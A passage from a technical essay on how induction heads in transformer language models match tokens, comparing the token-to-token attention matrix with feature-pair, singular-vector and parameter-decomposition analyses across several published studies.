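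The start token also affects how much attention the matches get. If it scores as high as a match, one earlier occurrence of A gets half the attention, while nine together get 90%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that this works like a standard statistical correction that adds a small constant to every count so that a single observation doesn't determine the prediction.

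D'Angelo and colleagues study sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens, under a rule that changes from sequence to sequence. In their construction, k first-layer heads each copy the token from a different distance back. The second layer's matrix then has k blocks, and block i is β_i times the identity. The first block corresponds to M, the second is the term from the earlier table that matches one more token of context, and each later block matches one further token. A source position's score is the sum of β_i over the tokens that match, so a match on the last two tokens gets e^(β_2) times the attention of a match on the last token alone. Their trained models showed the predicted attention patterns.

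A pretrained model behaves similarly on prose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures attention relative to each head's average at the same distance. Over all heads, positions after a two-token match received more than twice the attention of positions after a one-token match. If this came from a single added term, β_2 would be a little over 0.7. In some heads the ratio was about ten, which would require β_2 to be about 2.3. The classic one-token pattern accounted for less than 2% of all attention, though this doesn't measure its contribution to the predictions.

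The two-layer model in *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* can also use context that M leaves out. When the text contains A X B, then C X D, then A X, M has the same entry for B and D, but the model gave B an average probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. As the distinguishing token moved further back, B's logit lead over D fell from 2.65 to 1.37, then to 0.32, and then disappeared.

When the same phrase repeats, context can't separate the occurrences. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) repeated a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one mostly to the first, and another about equally to all of them.

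M alone would give each of six earlier matches a sixth of the attention. If another term lowered the score by 1 for each repetition further back, the latest match would get 0.63 of the attention. If that term favored earlier matches by the same amount, the first would get 0.63. The same diagonal could therefore produce all three patterns, depending on the distance preference, but Saanum and Schulz didn't trace the patterns to the weights.

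They then scrambled the words in the third repetition, and two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. They also tested a mix of three different orderings of the same words. One head at first attended to the words that had followed the current word in all three orderings, but after a few repetitions it attended mainly to those from the current ordering.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, found such adaptive heads in the later layers of several models, while the induction heads in earlier layers did not adapt. One test sentence mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then says that after seeing the Alamo the speaker realised how much they liked "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a non-adaptive one attended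 to both about equally. The word before the last "San" is "liked", which precedes neither earlier "San", so a longer exact match wouldn't help and the model has to connect the Alamo with San Antonio.

Saanum and colleagues also deleted a previous-token head in the layer just before one adaptive head. The adaptive head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the text, but it lost almost all of its preference for those from the correct context. They conclude that the deleted head helps pass on information about the wider context.

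Another possible explanation is redundancy. Other previous-token heads may have preserved the information in the keys that a one-token match needs, while the deletion removed information about the token before the current one from the query, which a longer match needs. Removing the head's output from only the keys, and then from only the queries, would show which input the preference depends on.

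## What replaces the matrix in models with more layers and MLPs?

In a larger model, M still gives the exact value of one term in the attention score, up to normalisation. But this term may be a small share of the score, and many of the other terms are no longer products of weight matrices with a token at each end.

MLPs are the main reason the token-to-token matrix doesn't carry over to these models. An MLP applies a non-linear function to its inputs, so its output for a sum of two vectors isn't the sum of its outputs for each. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z − 1). If the current token's embedding contributes 0.8 to z and a previous-token head contributes another 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.6, but either contribution alone would give 0. The 0.6 depends on both the current and previous tokens, so we can't divide it between them.

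Even without MLPs, the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads per layer, a path can skip each attention layer or pass through one of its heads, so each layer multiplies the number of paths by 13. The input to the second layer has 13 paths, which gave us the 169 terms in the derivation of M. The input to the sixth layer has 13^5 = 371,293 paths, and pairing them gives about 138 billion terms. We can avoid this growth by treating each component's output as a single part instead of tracing it back through earlier layers, but then the parts no longer correspond to tokens. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) takes this approach for both heads and MLPs.

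A head may also match information that no single token contains. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia at the position of "a", which the later head's keys then read. This is K-composition, but neither "a" nor the token before it explains the attention. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

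### Treating the first MLP as part of the embedding

The first MLP is easier to handle than the later ones. If we remove the first layer's attention, this MLP reads only one token's embedding at each position. There are only 50,000 possible inputs, so we can run each one through the MLP and store the result. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, calls this the token's effective embedding. Writing e_a for the vector of token a, the repaired matrix has the entries

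M′[a, b] = e_a^T W_QK W_OV e_b.

M′ still has rank at most 64, and we can measure its diagonal in the same ways as before. If the previous-token head is in the first layer, only the left-hand embedding changes, because in GPT-2 each layer's attention comes before its MLP.

The motivation was a finding from earlier research on GPT-2 small. Where a circuit needs the identity of a token, the first MLP's output often matters more than the embedding itself. *Copy Suppression* tested this by deleting the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP. Over 3,000 documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers can evidently do without the plain embedding, so an M built from W_E could have a weak diagonal even for a head that matches tokens well. (The small improvement may have a separate cause. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so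 any of the original embedding left in the stream tends to raise the current token's own logit.)

The repair assumes that the first layer's attention has little effect on what the first MLP writes, and that no later layer changes how the stream represents the token. Both assumptions fail for words that span several tokens. The effective embedding of "alph" is the same whether or not "R" comes before it, so M′ has no row for "Ralph". In GPT-2, the first MLP also reads the positional signal, which is another complication.

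### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Researchers at Anthropic kept the bilinear form of the score and changed the units. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild residual-stream vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and its label describes the texts on which it is active. At position i, the stream is then

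x_i = β + Σ_f a_f(i) v_f + ε_i,

where v_f is the direction of feature f, a_f(i) is its activation (zero for most features), β is a constant vector, and ε_i is the error, meaning whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Substituting this into the score gives

x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) (v_f^T W_QK v_g) + terms containing β or ε.

The product in brackets is an entry in a feature-by-feature table, and the activations determine how much weight that entry gets on a particular text. M works the same way if we treat each token as a feature with activation 1 where it occurs and 0 elsewhere. W_OV is not in the formula because the dictionary describes the stream just before the induction head, after the previous-token head has written to it, so the copied token has its own features, such as "token after 'Mary'".

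Finally, we list the terms for one pair of positions in order of size and read their labels. As in component decomposition, we have to hold the normalisation factor fixed, and rotary encoding makes the products depend on the distance between the positions.

One of the examples comes from Claude Haiku 3.5. The text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later reaches "Aunt Mary" again, and the model predicts "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair contributed separately to the score. "Mary" in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. Here is how such a table might look, with invented numbers:

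| Query side | Token after "Mary" | Name of aunt or uncle | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Error | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

If the head used only one direction on each side, the four labelled entries would form a rank-1 matrix, so the product of the two small entries (the cross terms) would equal the product of the two large ones. Kamath and colleagues found no strong cross terms and concluded that the rank is at least 2. They call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since several other kinds of pair also contributed.

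### What the error terms cost

The nine numbers in the table add up to 6.0, the head's full score. The labelled pairs account for 5.2 of it, and the other 0.8 involves an error in the query, the key, or both. These errors compound, so if the dictionary recovered 90% of the query and 90% of the key, pairs of features would account for only 81% of the score.

Even a small error can matter, because the softmax depends on differences between positions. Suppose the right position scores 1.0 higher than its closest competitor, and the error terms are 0.8 at the right position and 0 at the competitor. Then the labelled pairs explain only a fifth of the lead. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to identify those that kept attention away from the competitors.

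Error terms also stop us from tracing a feature back to its source. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attended to the correct option through a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues could not work out in detail how the model computed that feature, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

### Both halves of an induction circuit

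The feature table explains where a head attends, but we still need to know which earlier head supplied the features in its keys. The number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a dictionary at every layer and trace links only between neighbouring layers, so each link passes through at most one head. Head h contributes

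a_s a_t (v_t^T W_OV v_s) A_h

to the link from feature s to feature t, where A_h is its attention from t's position to s's. The price is that links through an MLP are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the text at hand.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again. The heads that carried "Sally" forward combined two rules, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate.

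An earlier group of heads copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where it became a "last token was Aunt" feature. These heads serve as the previous-token head, but their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key. So they seem to find the preceding token at least partly by its content, whereas the fixed-offset heads that Cheng and colleagues studied rely almost entirely on position. The analysis of Aunt Sally left out positional effects, so we can't tell how much position contributed.

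### What takes the place of the diagonal

Luger and colleagues computed feature pairs for the rhyming head described earlier, which attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Their dictionary has ten million features.

| | Query feature | Key feature |
|---|---|---|
| Literal induction | current token is X | token after X |
| Rhyming head | "-ea" sound at the end of a line | line break after an "ee" sound |

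The head's output used the same pair as literal induction, with "current token is a line break" leading to "say a line break".

In the table of feature pairs, matches lie off the diagonal because "current token is X" and "token after X" are different features in the dictionary. The same is true of matches between two tokens for the same node in the path-finding model. The trace and eigenvalue ratio of the table would therefore be of little use for detecting matches. Instead, we have to look for large entries whose two feature labels refer to the same thing, so the result depends on how good the labels are.

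We could restore a diagonal by putting W_OV back. If V_1 holds the feature directions at the previous-token head's layer and V_2 holds those at the induction head's layer, then V_2^T W_QK W_OV V_1 pairs "current token is X" with itself, provided that both layers share a dictionary. This is M with features in place of tokens. It covers only the direct route between the two heads. With ten million features, it would have 10^14 entries, 40,000 times as many as M, but computing a single row from the factored form would still take little compute.

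Sometimes the pattern we are looking for is a negative diagonal. The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" also attends from a country to cities that don't belong to it. In 185 sentences that each listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. Luger and colleagues computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, then subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys. The resulting vectors had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 for countries and their own cities, and about zero for other pairs. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were slightly similar (0.17), so the head's weights had reversed the sign. But on ordinary text, this rule accounted for only part of what the head did.

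The eigenvalues of W_QK can still help with heads like this one. Kamath and colleagues found that they were mostly positive in heads that respond when two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow", and mostly negative in heads that respond when two things don't, such as "banana" and "red".

How much we need features may depend on the layer. In Claude Haiku 3.5, early induction heads often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. A token-to-token matrix with effective embeddings is therefore more reasonable for the early heads.

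### Singular vectors of W_QK

We can also find units for the table without training a dictionary. The singular value decomposition writes W_QK as

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T,

with at most 64 terms for a head of dimension 64. Each term has a query direction u_k, a key direction v_k and a strength σ_k, and it contributes (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j) to the score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that these directions tend to line up with the features a head uses, if the model represents features linearly.

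For a given prompt and pair of positions, ACC++, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, splits each earlier component's output along these 64 directions. It then removes the resulting pieces in order of their effect on the attention weight until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the "signals" that caused the attention, and repeating the process for the heads that wrote them traces a circuit. Rotary encoding would normally require a different decomposition for each distance, but ACC++ applies the rotation to the residual-stream vectors and so needs only one per head.

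Most signals used a single direction. To test whether the signals were interpretable, the paper used one language model to describe each signal and another to judge whether the description fitted. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than random ones, which is a fairly lenient standard. 63% of signals met it in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

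These experiments use prompts where the model has to choose between two names, so they test induction only indirectly, but they show that one head can match different signals on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the correct name to the end of the sentence. When that name came second, the head matched a "second item in a parallel pair" signal that four earlier heads had written at the name. When it came first, the head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. Head 5.9, however, received nearly the same signals in both cases.

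Singular vectors are less suitable for literal token matching. In the idealised head described earlier, W_QK is a multiple of W_OV^T and all 64 singular values are equal. Any rotation of the 64 directions gives an equally valid decomposition, so no single direction is meaningful by itself. Each token's match is spread over all 64 and is visible only in the full product, M.

### Splitting the weights into learned parts

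Parameter decomposition learns the units from both the weights and the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs only a few subcomponents and the rest can be switched off in any combination. The resulting decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, and a typical position needed about 205 of them.

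Since W_Q and W_K are now sums, W_QK becomes a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. In the model's second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents were in use, so each head has a table of only 720 pairs at each distance. One pair produced most of the attention to recent tokens. Its query subcomponent was active on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%, and the two interacted most strongly at short distances. Removing the pair destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head with a moderate or strong tendency towards it.

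This matters for M because the pair spans several heads. The strongest previous-token head in that layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but others contribute, and the heads seem to read largely different parts of the stream. An M computed from one head would miss what the others copy. Barez and colleagues likewise describe induction heads as parts of wider circuits of features. However, Braun and colleagues didn't study how subcomponents in one attention layer feed those in another, so their work has no counterpart of the K-composition matrix.

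The decomposition is also approximate. When the model ran on only the subcomponents marked as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that loss after about a tenth of its training.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each weight component to a feature in the model's activations. In head 5.5 of GPT-2 small, an induction head, one query component is active on names and one key component is active on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the induction pattern. But the pair has rank one, so it can't by itself direct "John" to the token after "John" rather than the token after "Mary" unless its components respond differently to the two names. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the more specific signal. The choice of name must come partly from something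 else, such as the other components in the head that they only partly understand.

They also tested whether a language model could pick out the one example that didn't belong to a component. Guessing would score 0.20. Braun and colleagues' method scored 0.20 on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on one from Qwen-3-8B, while the new method scored 0.62 and 0.57. This comparison comes from the paper that proposed the new method, but it gives some reason to doubt that the results from the four-layer model will carry over to larger ones.

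### Which results hold beyond one prompt?

Every method in this section has a part that stays fixed and a part that we have to compute again for each text.

| Method | Fixed for the model | Computed for each text |
|---|---|---|
| M, with or without effective embeddings | every entry | the previous-token head's attention |
| QK attributions | products between feature directions | activations, errors and the ranked list of pairs |
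| ACC++ | singular vectors and values | signals and circuits |
| Parameter decomposition | subcomponents and their interaction strengths | which subcomponents matter and how much they add to a score |

Feature dictionaries and subcomponents also depend on the text used to train them, so their fixed parts depend less purely on the model's weights than M does. QK attributions and ACC++ mainly explain what the model does on one prompt, while parameter decomposition is meant to describe the weights in general.

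Explanations of single prompts can suggest a rule that is too broad. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, the feature pairs suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.
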